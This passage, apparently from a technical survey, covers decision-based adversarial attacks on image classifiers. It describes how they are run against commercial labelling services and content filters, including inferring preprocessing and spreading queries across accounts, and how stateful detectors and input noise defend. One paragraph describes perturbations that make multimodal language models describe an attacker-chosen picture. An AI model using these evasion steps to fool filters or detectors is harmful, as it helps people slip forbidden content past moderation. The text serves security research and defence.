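Changing the distance limit can reverse a result. After 5,000 queries, L-AutoDA's program had succeeded on 0.5% of images at a limit of 0.5, but its mean distance was 0.62 with little variation. At a limit of 1.0, nearly all of those runs would have counted as successes, and the program would have easily beaten the Boundary Attack.

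Results also depend on how distance is measured. An L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixel values if the rest change little, which an L∞ limit forbids. HopSkipJump scored only 12.7% on ResNet-50 in the ADBA test, which used an L∞ limit. In the ImageNet tests of Duwe and colleagues, which used the L2 distance, its median perturbation after 30,000 queries was 2.67, a typical change of about 1.8 grey levels. The larger query allowance explains some of this difference, but the choice of measure probably explains much of it.

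Mean query counts are also misleading because they cover only successful runs, so an attack that fails on difficult images can still have a low mean. In the ADBA table, HopSkipJump and RayS have similar means on ResNet-50, at 1,220 and 1,244 queries, although HopSkipJump failed on seven images out of eight.

Comparing attacks that stop at similar distances gives a fairer estimate of the savings. In the low-frequency tests of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, the plain Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,020 queries to bring untargeted perturbations on a ResNet-50 down to a typical change of 8 grey levels, and 1,128 with low-frequency noise. ADBA-md needed 273 queries for a limit of 13 grey levels, about a fifteenth as many as the plain attack and a quarter as many as the low-frequency version. Both ratios overstate the gain somewhat, because the looser limit is easier to reach. The two studies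 may also have used differently trained versions of the network.

### Where random walks still compete

No published comparison covers all the recent attacks. Yuan and colleagues did not test ADBA, CGBA or TtBA, another recent attack that exploits the boundary's geometry. They also left out attacks that use a surrogate model, saying these need more resources. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues included a random-walk attack. The attacks therefore have to be ranked separately for each setting.

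| Setting | Ahead in published tests | Random walks and evolutionary attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, L∞, ImageNet, up to 10,000 queries | ADBA-md | not in the test |
| Targeted, L∞, up to 5,000 queries | GuidedRay | not in the test |
| Untargeted, L2, ordinary ImageNet ResNets, up to about 3,000 queries | Triangle Attack | behind |
| Untargeted, L2, ImageNet average, 30,000 queries | DACES | ahead, with the 2019 evolutionary attack a close second |
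| Untargeted, L2, CIFAR-10, up to about 7,000 queries | AutoDA | ahead |
| Untargeted, L2, CIFAR-10, 20,000 queries | Sign-OPT | slightly behind |
| Untargeted, L2, CIFAR-100, up to 30,000 queries | CGBA and HopSkipJump | behind |

The plain Boundary Attack is no longer competitive in the number of queries it needs. Its descendants still are when perturbations are measured in L2, the images are large and the attacker can make tens of thousands of queries. Other methods now do better when only a few hundred queries are available or when the limit applies to each pixel value separately (an L∞ limit). A walk that adds Gaussian noise is badly suited to an L∞ limit because a few pixel values always receive much more noise than the rest, and those few determine whether the image stays within the limit.

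In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the walks may be stronger than the table suggests. In 2019, Brunner and colleagues' biased walk, using Perlin noise and the mask but no surrogate, succeeded on 46% of photographs within 5,000 queries, with a typical change of 13 grey levels. GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% within the same number of queries, with a limit of 51 per pixel value. The networks and distance measures differ, however. Brunner's team also started from the closest photograph in a collection, an advantage more like the one GuidedRay had in its test with 30 photographs, where it reached 77.4%. Running both attacks on the same images under both limits would show which is better.

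## Do these attacks work against deployed prediction services?

Most of the results so far come from models that researchers ran on their own computers. A company that sells image recognition over the internet keeps its model on its own servers, and customers pay for answers about the images they send. The Boundary Attack needs only those answers, but researchers have tried it on commercial services with very few images.

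### The first tests, on Clarifai and Google

In 2017, Brendel and colleagues attacked two models that the company Clarifai offered online, one that recognised more than 500 brands and one that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. They chose photographs in which the logo or face was clearly visible, cropped them, shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels and checked that Clarifai identified them correctly. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the name with the highest score. The attack succeeded if Clarifai gave a different name or no name.

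The paper shows five attacked images for each model. Most of the perturbations had an MSE between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of about 8 to 25 grey levels per pixel value. The median change on VGG-19 was 0.14 grey levels, so the changes on Clarifai were roughly 60 to 190 times as large. Brendel and colleagues judged most of the images close to indistinguishable from the originals. That judgement seems generous at the upper end, because noise of 25 grey levels is easy to see on a smooth surface.

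For a few images, including logos of Shell and SAP, an MSE of about 10⁻⁷ was enough to change the label. In an ordinary image file of this size, that means changing about 200 of the 30,000 pixel values by one grey level. Images whose labels change so easily were probably already close to the decision boundary.

Brendel and colleagues concluded that Clarifai's models were harder to attack than ImageNet networks. But the paper doesn't say how many queries the attack used, and stopping the walk early would also have left a large perturbation.

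Brunner and colleagues tested their biased version of the walk on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of often overlapping labels for each picture. An attack that required the top label to be exactly "bear" could get stuck whenever "grizzly bear" ranked first, while an untargeted attack could succeed with a harmless change of label from one cat breed to another.

They therefore defined success over groups of labels. To turn a person into a bear, they used the criterion described earlier, which accepts any kind of bear and rules out labels that suggest a person. To make pedestrians disappear, they required that no label in the list be "pedestrian" or a related word such as "person", "walking", "head" or "clothes". This is stricter than the criterion for an ordinary untargeted attack, which only requires that the correct label no longer rank first.

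After 346 queries, Google labelled a photograph of a person "bear" with 65% confidence. The only other labels were "carnivore" and "grizzly bear". In the second test, Google initially labelled a street scene "pedestrian" with 91% confidence. After 1,000 queries, the labels included several kinds of car and "fun", but nothing about people. The changes were still visible in both pictures. Brunner and colleagues thought the pictures would fool an unsuspecting person, but they didn't test this with viewers.

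Each result comes from a single image. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) notes that the few label-only attacks tried on commercial systems had used only three to five images because queries cost money. Dong and colleagues' test on Tencent's face service used only ten pairs of photographs. Such tests show that an attack can work on a commercial model, but they are too small to show how often it does.

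### What the queries cost

Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists label detection as free for the first 1,000 images each month, then $1.50 per 1,000 up to five million and $1.00 per 1,000 after that. The attack also takes time, because each proposal in a random walk depends on the answer to the previous one. The times below assume half a second per query.

| Queries | Example | Price | Time |
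|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | the pedestrian image | free, or $1.50 if the free allowance is used up | 8 minutes |
| 15,000 | the limit per image in the 2019 ImageNet test | $21 | 2 hours |
| 1.2 million | a converged walk on ResNet-50 | about $1,800 | 7 days |

Cost therefore does little to deter someone who wants one image and can accept some visible noise. It matters much more to researchers, who need many images to measure a success rate. Repeating the 2019 test of 1,000 images on Google's service would take up to 15 million queries and cost about $17,500.

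The delay affects some attacks less than others. HopSkipJump queries the model in large batches, which an attacker can submit all at once if the service allows it. The Boundary Attack can save time only by testing several proposals in parallel, and whenever one succeeds, some of the others are wasted.

### What happens to the image before classification

Prediction services accept ordinary image files, so an attacker has to round each proposed image to whole-number pixel values before sending it. Rounding would erase the median ImageNet perturbation reported in 2017, and it also cancels small steps in the random walk.

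Suppose a 100 × 100 colour image typically differs from the original by 8 grey levels per value, and the attack uses its default step sizes of 0.01. A proposal then changes a typical value by about 0.1 of a level, so rounding to whole levels will usually undo the change to all 30,000 values. The model gives the same answer as before, which the attack counts as a success, so it enlarges its steps until the rounded proposals differ from the current image. Larger steps cross the decision boundary more often, and the walk ends further from the original. This might explain part of the large perturbations on Clarifai, although the paper doesn't describe how the researchers handled rounding.

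Other label-only attacks have the same problem. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that binary searches in published attacks often use differences far smaller than one grey level, so many of these attacks need substantial changes before they can run on a real service.

Services also crop, resize or compress pictures to suit the network. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how this affects attacks by placing one such operation at a time in front of a ResNet-18. They ran the untargeted Boundary Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 5,000 queries each, tried several step sizes for the attack and reported the best result. "Nearest", "bicubic" and "bilinear" are common ways of calculating the pixels of the smaller picture. The last column gives the result when the attacker knows about the operation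 and allows for it.

| Step before the network | Mean L2 distance | Typical change in grey levels | Mean L2 distance, attacker allows for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 3.0 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest | 21.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 25.7 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 32.7 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

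Nearest-neighbor resizing keeps about one pixel in 21. Noise in the discarded pixels increases the L2 distance but can't affect the label. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that a single processing step can make these attacks up to seven times less effective, which matches the increase from 4.6 to 32.7.

Measured in grey levels, the effect on what a person would see seems smaller. A 1,024 × 1,024 picture has about 21 times as many values as a 224 × 224 one, so equally strong noise produces an L2 distance 4.6 times as large. Cropping or nearest-neighbour resizing does not increase the noise the attack needs in each value. Bicubic and bilinear resizing blend neighbouring pixels, so independent noise partly cancels out and the attack needs noise up to about 50% stronger.

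An attacker who knows the resizing method can avoid the waste. They shrink the picture themselves, run the attack on the small version, and calculate the smallest change to the original that makes it shrink to the attacked version. With nearest-neighbor resizing, they change only the pixels that the service keeps.

Attackers can't get around compression this way, because compression rounds the image data. For these cases, Sitawarin and colleagues modified HopSkipJump to apply the service's processing to each random copy before sending it, which favours changes that survive the processing. With strong JPEG compression (quality 60), the ordinary attack ended at a mean distance of 9.2 and the modified one at 1.5. Without compression, the ordinary attack reached 3.6. Compression therefore made the system easier to fool for an attacker who allowed for it, probably because a tiny change can push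 a value across one of JPEG's rounding thresholds and become a larger change in the image the network receives.

*From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that JPEG filtering, median smoothing and reducing the number of grey levels each made the Boundary Attack ineffective on every dataset tested. It explains that many attacks stop as soon as the image crosses the boundary, so light filtering is enough to move it back. This is a good reason to expect filters to work against an attacker who ignores them, but the JPEG result for HopSkipJump suggests they offer much less protection against an attacker who accounts for them.

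The attacker first has to find out how the service preprocesses images, and Sitawarin and colleagues show how to do this using only predicted labels.

1. The attacker searches for two pictures that differ by one grey level in a single pixel value but receive different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
2. They guess a processing step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alter both pictures in ways that this step would erase.
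3. If the guess is right, both labels always stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change, because both pictures are so close to the boundary.

The researchers tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using ten per experiment. Identifying a commonly used resizing method took an average of 49 queries, and identifying JPEG compression took 70. If the attacker had to consider every size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632, which would cost less than a dollar at Google's price. The attacker pays this once per service and can then attack any number of pictures.

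Choosing good step sizes can help an attack more than knowing how the service processes its inputs. In the cropping test, the Boundary Attack ended at a mean distance of 11.1 with its default step sizes and 5.3 with the best ones tried. Knowing about the crop as well reduced the distance only to 4.6. An attacker on a paid service would need extra queries to find good step sizes.

### When a rejected query costs more than an accepted one

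Many of the systems that attackers want to fool are filters, for example those that keep nudity off a social network. A user can upload hundreds of harmless pictures without trouble, but rejected uploads may lead to a suspended or closed account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of query separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{total} \cdot c_0 + Q_{flagged} \cdot c_{flagged}$$

Here $Q_{total}$ is the number of queries and $c_0$ is the small cost of each one. $Q_{flagged}$ is the number of queries the filter rejects, and $c_{flagged}$ is the much higher extra cost of each rejection.

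In a test of the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, the original image's label stood for the one a filter would reject. The attack needed a median of 4,555 queries to get within an L2 distance of 10 from the original, or about 7 grey levels per pixel. Of these queries, 84% received the label the attacker was trying to avoid. On a real filter, that would mean about 3,800 rejected uploads for one picture. If a website closed an account after ten rejections, the attacker would need about 380 accounts.

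A random walk can hardly avoid a high share of rejections, because most of its proposals land on the original label's side of the boundary. In the flat-boundary calculation, about 69% of queries would receive the original label even with the best step sizes. Debenedetti and colleagues show that attackers can redesign some other label-only attacks to cause fewer rejections, usually by making more queries in total.

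An attacker who knows which company's content filter a website uses may also be able to run the walk on a paid account with that company and upload only the finished picture to the website. Kim and colleagues prepared profile pictures this way on Amazon's service, then uploaded them to dating apps. Companies that sell content filters expect to receive forbidden pictures and normally charge the same for every answer. The approach could fail if the website resizes or compresses pictures differently, or if the filter company detects the long series of similar queries.

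### Tests on current commercial models

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the label-only attack ADBA with their own, DPAttack, on four commercial image-labelling services, using photographs from ImageNet. Both attacks flip blocks of pixel values, but DPAttack starts from a pattern based on the picture's own frequencies instead of raising every value. The table shows untargeted attacks that could change each value by at most 13 grey levels.

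| Service | ADBA, success | ADBA, median queries | DPAttack, success | DPAttack, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 61 | 100% | 23 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 26 | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 25 | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 25 | 90% | 21 |

With a limit of 26 grey levels, the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size separately for each picture succeeded on 97% to 100% of pictures on every service, with a median of 15 to 17 queries. At Google's price, 21 queries cost about three cents.

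These attacks have an easier goal than the ones that produced the bear and removed the pedestrians. Labelling services have many overlapping labels, so some untargeted successes may be harmless, such as replacing one cat breed with another. Uniform blocks 13 grey levels lighter or darker are also often visible. To save money, Liu and colleagues tested only the strongest competing attack from their earlier experiments, so the results don't show how a random walk would perform on these services.

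Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, are a newer target. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the one each model received.

Their attack first covers parts of the image and records how a model's descriptions change, to find the regions that most affect its answers. It then computes gradients on a group of open models and concentrates the perturbation in those regions. The attack succeeded in up to 93% of cases when the researchers mapped the regions with an open model, without querying the commercial model beforehand, and in up to 97% when they mapped them by querying the commercial model. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of no more than about 8 grey levels.

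In principle, an attacker could run the Boundary Attack on such a model by asking it to describe the picture and counting the picture as adversarial if the description mentions a bear. But these models may describe the same picture differently each time, so one chance mention of a bear could make the walk accept an image that usually fails and continue from it. If transfer attacks already succeed this often without queries, attackers have little reason to deal with that problem.

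This is a marked change from 2019, when the transfer attack in Brunner and colleagues' ImageNet test succeeded on only 9% of images. That attack used a single surrogate, an ordinary pretrained network whose adversarial examples transferred poorly, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy combined several kinds of open model.

### Do real attackers use these methods?

There is little evidence that they do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes a joint project in which academic and industry researchers could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to fool a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same lack of evidence for attacks on network intrusion detection systems.

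Neither finding rules out label-only attacks, which don't use gradients, but some of the obstacles described in the 2026 paper apply to them too. Outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector, and the features of network traffic depend on each other, so attackers can't vary them freely the way they can vary pixels. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes that need no queries and no knowledge of the model.

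*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews examples that their sources describe as real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It separates malicious attacks from those that academics carried out on real products without malice. It also has a category for attacks that someone would have the ability and motive to carry out but that may be unconfirmed. The tests on Clarifai and Google belong in the academic category.

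*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) also looks for real cases, including a study of a deployed phishing-page detector. It describes one incident as a genuine case of evasion but says it was "more of a brute-force attack". It also discusses data leaks that give attackers a copy of the model, which they can query without limit on their own computers. But an attacker with a full copy could also compute gradients, so they would rarely need a random walk.

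The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attackers don't use label-only methods. Companies have little reason to publicise successful attacks, and an adversarial picture that works looks like any other upload. But attackers also have easier options. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, blur it or try a different one, which takes a few attempts instead of thousands.

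## Can a service detect or disrupt the walk?

A service can inspect every image an attacker sends. The Boundary Attack sends thousands of near-copies of one image, and they become more alike as the steps shrink. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared consecutive queries from several attacks on ImageNet and found that the average L2 distance between them was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

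A service can learn little from a single query, since a half-finished adversarial image may look like any noisy photograph. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) therefore proposed a defence that stores past queries and flags new ones that resemble them too closely.

### Stateful detection, step by step

1. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, turns each incoming picture into a list of 256 numbers.
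2. The service finds the 50 lists closest to the new one among those it has stored for the same account, and averages the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query as part of an attack. Otherwise it stores the new list and carries on.
4. After a flag, the service clears the account's history and can close the account. It may wait for a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which one triggered the alarm.

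Comparing the pixels directly would work badly. Shifting a picture slightly changes nearly every pixel value, and the service would have to keep full copies of its customers' pictures. Chen and colleagues instead trained the encoder on pairs of pictures to minimise

$$\|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\right)$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the lists for a picture and a slightly altered version of it, such as a rotated or brightened one, and the first term pulls them together. The lists $e_j$ and $e_n$ belong to two different pictures, and the second term pushes them apart until their distance reaches $m$, which was about 3.2.

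Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold for the same rate of false alarms, but the gain levels off at about 50. A larger number also delays detection, because the service must collect that many queries before it can flag anything. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a customer submitted all of them in random order.

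They then ran targeted Boundary Attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 levels on the 0–255 scale. Every attack succeeded, after an average of 14,720 queries, but the detector flagged each attack an average of 288 times. If every flag closes an account, the attacker needs about 288 accounts to make one adversarial image.

That is one flag every 51 queries, so each time the detector caught the walk almost as soon as it had 50 queries to compare. The number of accounts an attack needs is therefore proportional to its number of queries. An attack that finished in 273 queries, the median for ADBA-md on ResNet-50, would need only five or six accounts if its queries were as similar to one another as the walk's.

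### Blacklight's fingerprints

Finding the nearest stored lists takes longer as the history grows. Blacklight replaces the search with a table lookup.

1. It rounds every pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50 grey levels.
2. It writes all the values in one row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. (For MNIST and ImageNet, the window covers 50 values.) A 32 × 32 colour image gives 3,053 windows.
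3. It applies a one-way hash to each window, a function that turns the values into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A secret random number goes into the hash as well.
4. It keeps the 50 numerically highest codes as the picture's fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than 25 of its codes also appear in a single stored fingerprint, whichever customer sent the earlier picture.

If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by one grey level, about one value in 50 crosses a rounding boundary. A window keeps its code if none of its 20 values crosses one, and the chance of that is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. The fingerprints of the original and changed images should therefore share roughly 30 of their 50 codes and trigger a flag. The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs share very few.

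Li and colleagues ran 100 targeted Boundary Attacks on each of three datasets and 50 on ImageNet, with up to 100,000 queries each. Blacklight detected all of them, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

| Dataset | Average queries before the first flag | Share of the attack's queries flagged | Median queries to succeed without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19 | 61.6% | over 100,000 |
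| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 22 | 64.0% | over 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 68.8% | 2,076 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 94.9% | 69,509 |

Blacklight took longer to detect the Boundary Attack than the other four attacks, which it usually flagged within two to seven queries. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the walk's slow convergence.

Blacklight refuses to answer flagged queries instead of closing accounts. With this defense, no Boundary Attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, 82% of attackers succeeded by continuing after each detection, and the detector flagged only 1.0% of their queries. The share is low partly because the detector can flag at most one query in 51. The comparison also ignores the cost of new accounts, which the detector relies on. If a service closed an account for every query Blacklight flagged, a CIFAR-10 attack of median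 length would use up about 1,400 accounts.

### Detection and false alarms

A detector that flags similar pictures will sometimes flag honest customers. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attack queries but also flags more honest ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this trade-off, and its main theorem gives an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false alarm rate. The limit depends on how far apart ordinary pictures are, how widely the attack's queries scatter, and how evenly the encoder preserves distances.

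The theorem gives no useful numbers for real attacks, because its bound falls clearly below 100% only if the noise in the attack's queries is larger than the average distance between two unrelated pictures. The experiments are better evidence. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on a million small pictures and on ImageNet photographs. At every setting, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where lowering the threshold from 25 shared codes to 15 raised the false alarm rate from about zero to 0.74%.

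Hooda and colleagues simulated attacks that estimate a gradient from noisy copies of one image. They didn't simulate a random walk, whose queries drift step by step, so the exact rates may not carry over to the Boundary Attack.

False alarms also become more common as the store grows, because each new picture has more chances to match something. Suppose a new picture has a one in 100 million chance of accidentally matching any particular stored picture. The false alarm rate is then 0.01% with 10,000 stored pictures, 1% with a million, and 63% with 100 million. A rate measured on a test collection of a few thousand pictures can therefore be far lower than the rate a large service would have.

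Real traffic also contains many more near-copies than a test dataset does. A security camera sends nearly identical frames all day, and thousands of people may upload the same popular picture to a social network.

All these detection rates come from attacks that took no account of the detector, and attackers who know how one works can weaken it.

### Storage, many accounts and offline copies

Storage is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent Google's service its maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would generate 10.8 million lists, which would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost $0.14 a month to store. Blacklight's fingerprints are about three times as large, at 1,600 bytes each.

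Searching the stored queries can be slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel, whereas Blacklight checked a new fingerprint against 100,000 stored ones in a few milliseconds. They suggest emptying the store every day or two, which limits its size but also how far back the detector can look.

Keeping a separate query history for each account works only if accounts are hard to get, for example because each one needs its own phone number or credit card. Otherwise, an attacker can divide the queries among hundreds of accounts. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing each picture with everyone's past queries, but this produces more accidental matches.

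A service cannot detect queries that an attacker sends to a copy of the model on their own computer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails if an attacker learns the model's weights. The defence also cannot detect an attack prepared on a surrogate model, because the service receives only the finished image.

They therefore combined it with ensemble adversarial training, the 2017 defence against transfer attacks. With both defences in place, transferred adversarial examples made on a surrogate with the Carlini & Wagner attack succeeded 16.4% of the time, down from 59.1%, but the network's error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images against the combined defence, with an average of 391 flags.

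Stateful detection also doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any mistake by the model. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 92% accurate, so such an attacker would find a misclassified picture after submitting about 13 ordinary, unrelated ones on average.

### Newer detectors

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder built from CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, and adapted to give altered versions of a picture, including adversarial ones, similar lists of 512 numbers. The service flags a query if its list is similar enough to any stored one. The table gives the average number of queries before each detector flagged the Boundary Attack.

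| Dataset | Blacklight | PIHA | AdvQDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| GTSRB | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 238 | 229 | 3.0 |
| Flowers | 297 | 376 | 3.0 |
| Pets | 245 | 197 | 3.0 |

A service can detect the attack at about the third query at the earliest, because the first query is usually the original image and the second is a noisy starting image. No Boundary Attack succeeded against AdvQDet. On the flower photographs, 15% of attacks succeeded against Blacklight and 25% against PIHA.

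Wang and colleagues don't report a measured false alarm rate, which makes these results hard to judge because a detector that flagged every third query would score just as well. They reduce the harm from false alarms by returning the stored answer for the earlier picture instead of refusing to answer, so an honest customer who uploads two similar photographs would usually still get the right label.

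Blacklight's results also differ widely between the two papers. On ImageNet, it took 48 queries to detect the Boundary Attack in its designers' test and 238 in this one. On CIFAR-10, it took 28 and 3.2 queries, respectively. The two teams probably used different implementations of the attack, with different starting images and step sizes.

AdvQDet stores 2,048 bytes per query, or about 191 gigabytes for 100 million queries. Comparing a new picture with a million stored ones took 8 milliseconds on one graphics card.

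More recent detectors also examine how the queries develop. *Mind the gap*, a 2025 detector cited in *Dashed Line Defense*, analyses the updates from one query to the next. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust* first finds groups of similar queries, using secret randomness in the comparison. It then checks whether the model's probabilities for those queries are correlated over time, as they should be in an attack, where each query depends on earlier answers. The service can see these probabilities even if it returns only labels.

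The 2026 detector caught up to 100% of attacks, including the Boundary Attack, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with up to 42% for other detectors under the same conditions. The 2026 detector's designers expect the probabilities for similar frames from a security camera to be independent, which seems doubtful when a scene changes slowly. A 6% false alarm rate would also be high for a service that closed accounts automatically.

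The same paper describes a simpler detector that looks for accounts with many queries close to the decision boundary, where the model's two highest probabilities are almost equal. The paper's objection is that an attacker who has reached the boundary has nearly succeeded. The objection applies less to the Boundary Attack, which reaches the boundary early, while its image is still far from the original.

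### Making the labels unreliable

A service can also disrupt the walk without storing anything, by adding a little random noise to each picture before classifying it. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value typically moves the image about $\sigma$ perpendicular to a flat boundary, regardless of the number of pixel values. If the image is on the original class's side of the boundary, at distance $h$ from it, the model labels it adversarial with probability $P(Z > h/\sigma)$, where $Z$ is again a standard normal variable.

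For half of the images in the 2017 CIFAR-10 benchmark, the boundary was more than 0.13 away. If a service adds noise with $\sigma = 0.01$, or 2.6 grey levels, that distance is more than 13 standard deviations, so the noise almost never changes these images' labels. But the walk stays close to the boundary, and at a distance of 0.01 inside the original class, the noise makes 16% of answers wrongly adversarial.

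The Boundary Attack keeps a proposal after one adversarial answer to each of its two tests and never checks it again. If each test has a 16% chance of an adversarial answer, about one proposal in 39 passes both by luck. The walk then continues from an image that the model usually labels correctly. Smaller steps don't help because all the neighbouring images usually fail too, so the step sizes keep shrinking and the walk stalls.

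Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by running untargeted Boundary Attacks on 1,000 images. They counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance between the adversarial image and the original was at most 1.0.

| Noise, $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success, 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
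|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 84.6% |
| 0.001 | 91.3% | 33.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 20.0% |

The stronger noise lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It changed the label on 2.1% of ordinary images and, averaged over four label-only attacks, on about 25% of the attacks' queries. Doubling it to 0.02 lowered accuracy to 87.6%, so a service can't increase the noise much further without losing more accuracy. On ImageNet, noise of 0.01 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.5% and HopSkipJump's success rate after 20,000 queries from 99.6% to 8.4%.

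*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes the same compromise, in which the noise has to disturb the attacker as much as possible without changing many predictions. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses the model's confidence scores to identify inputs near the boundary, where noise should matter most, and adds random noise to the results for those inputs alone. Like gradient masking, this does not remove the model's adversarial examples.

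### Spending more queries to overcome the noise

An attacker can try to cancel out the noise by repeating each query and taking the most common answer. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) showed in *PopSkipJump* that simple repetition fails for the Boundary Attack. They attacked 500 MNIST digits on a network that replaced 5% of its answers with a random wrong label. The table shows how much further the median result was from the original than on the same network without these errors.

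| Attack | Increase in distance | Median queries with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 34-fold | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, each query sent three times | 32-fold | 82,716 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5-fold | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, each query sent three times | 1.3-fold | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 1.05-fold | 17,856 |

Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%. But the walk makes thousands of proposals and accepts every one that is wrongly labelled adversarial, so even a 0.7% error rate is enough to derail it. HopSkipJump is less affected because it averages many answers before it moves, although one wrong answer can still spoil its binary search.

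PopSkipJump adapts HopSkipJump to models that give noisy answers. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the current image and the original. It sends each search query where the answer should be most informative, and estimates both the position of the boundary and the amount of noise there. It then calculates how many random samples it needs to estimate the boundary's orientation as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise.

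If a fraction $\nu$ of yes-or-no answers is wrong at random, the number of samples needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\nu)^2$, which is 1.2 for an error rate of 5%, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with several random defences, including input noise and random cropping. After the same number of rounds, its adversarial images were about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump produced on the undefended networks. They conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness.

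This is consistent with the results of Byun and colleagues, who limited the number of queries, whereas PopSkipJump uses as many as it needs. At the highest noise levels it may need a million, which would cost roughly $1,500 at Google's price. Noise therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The extra queries also cluster around the same few images, so a service that combined noise with stateful detection would give its detector more near-copies to find.
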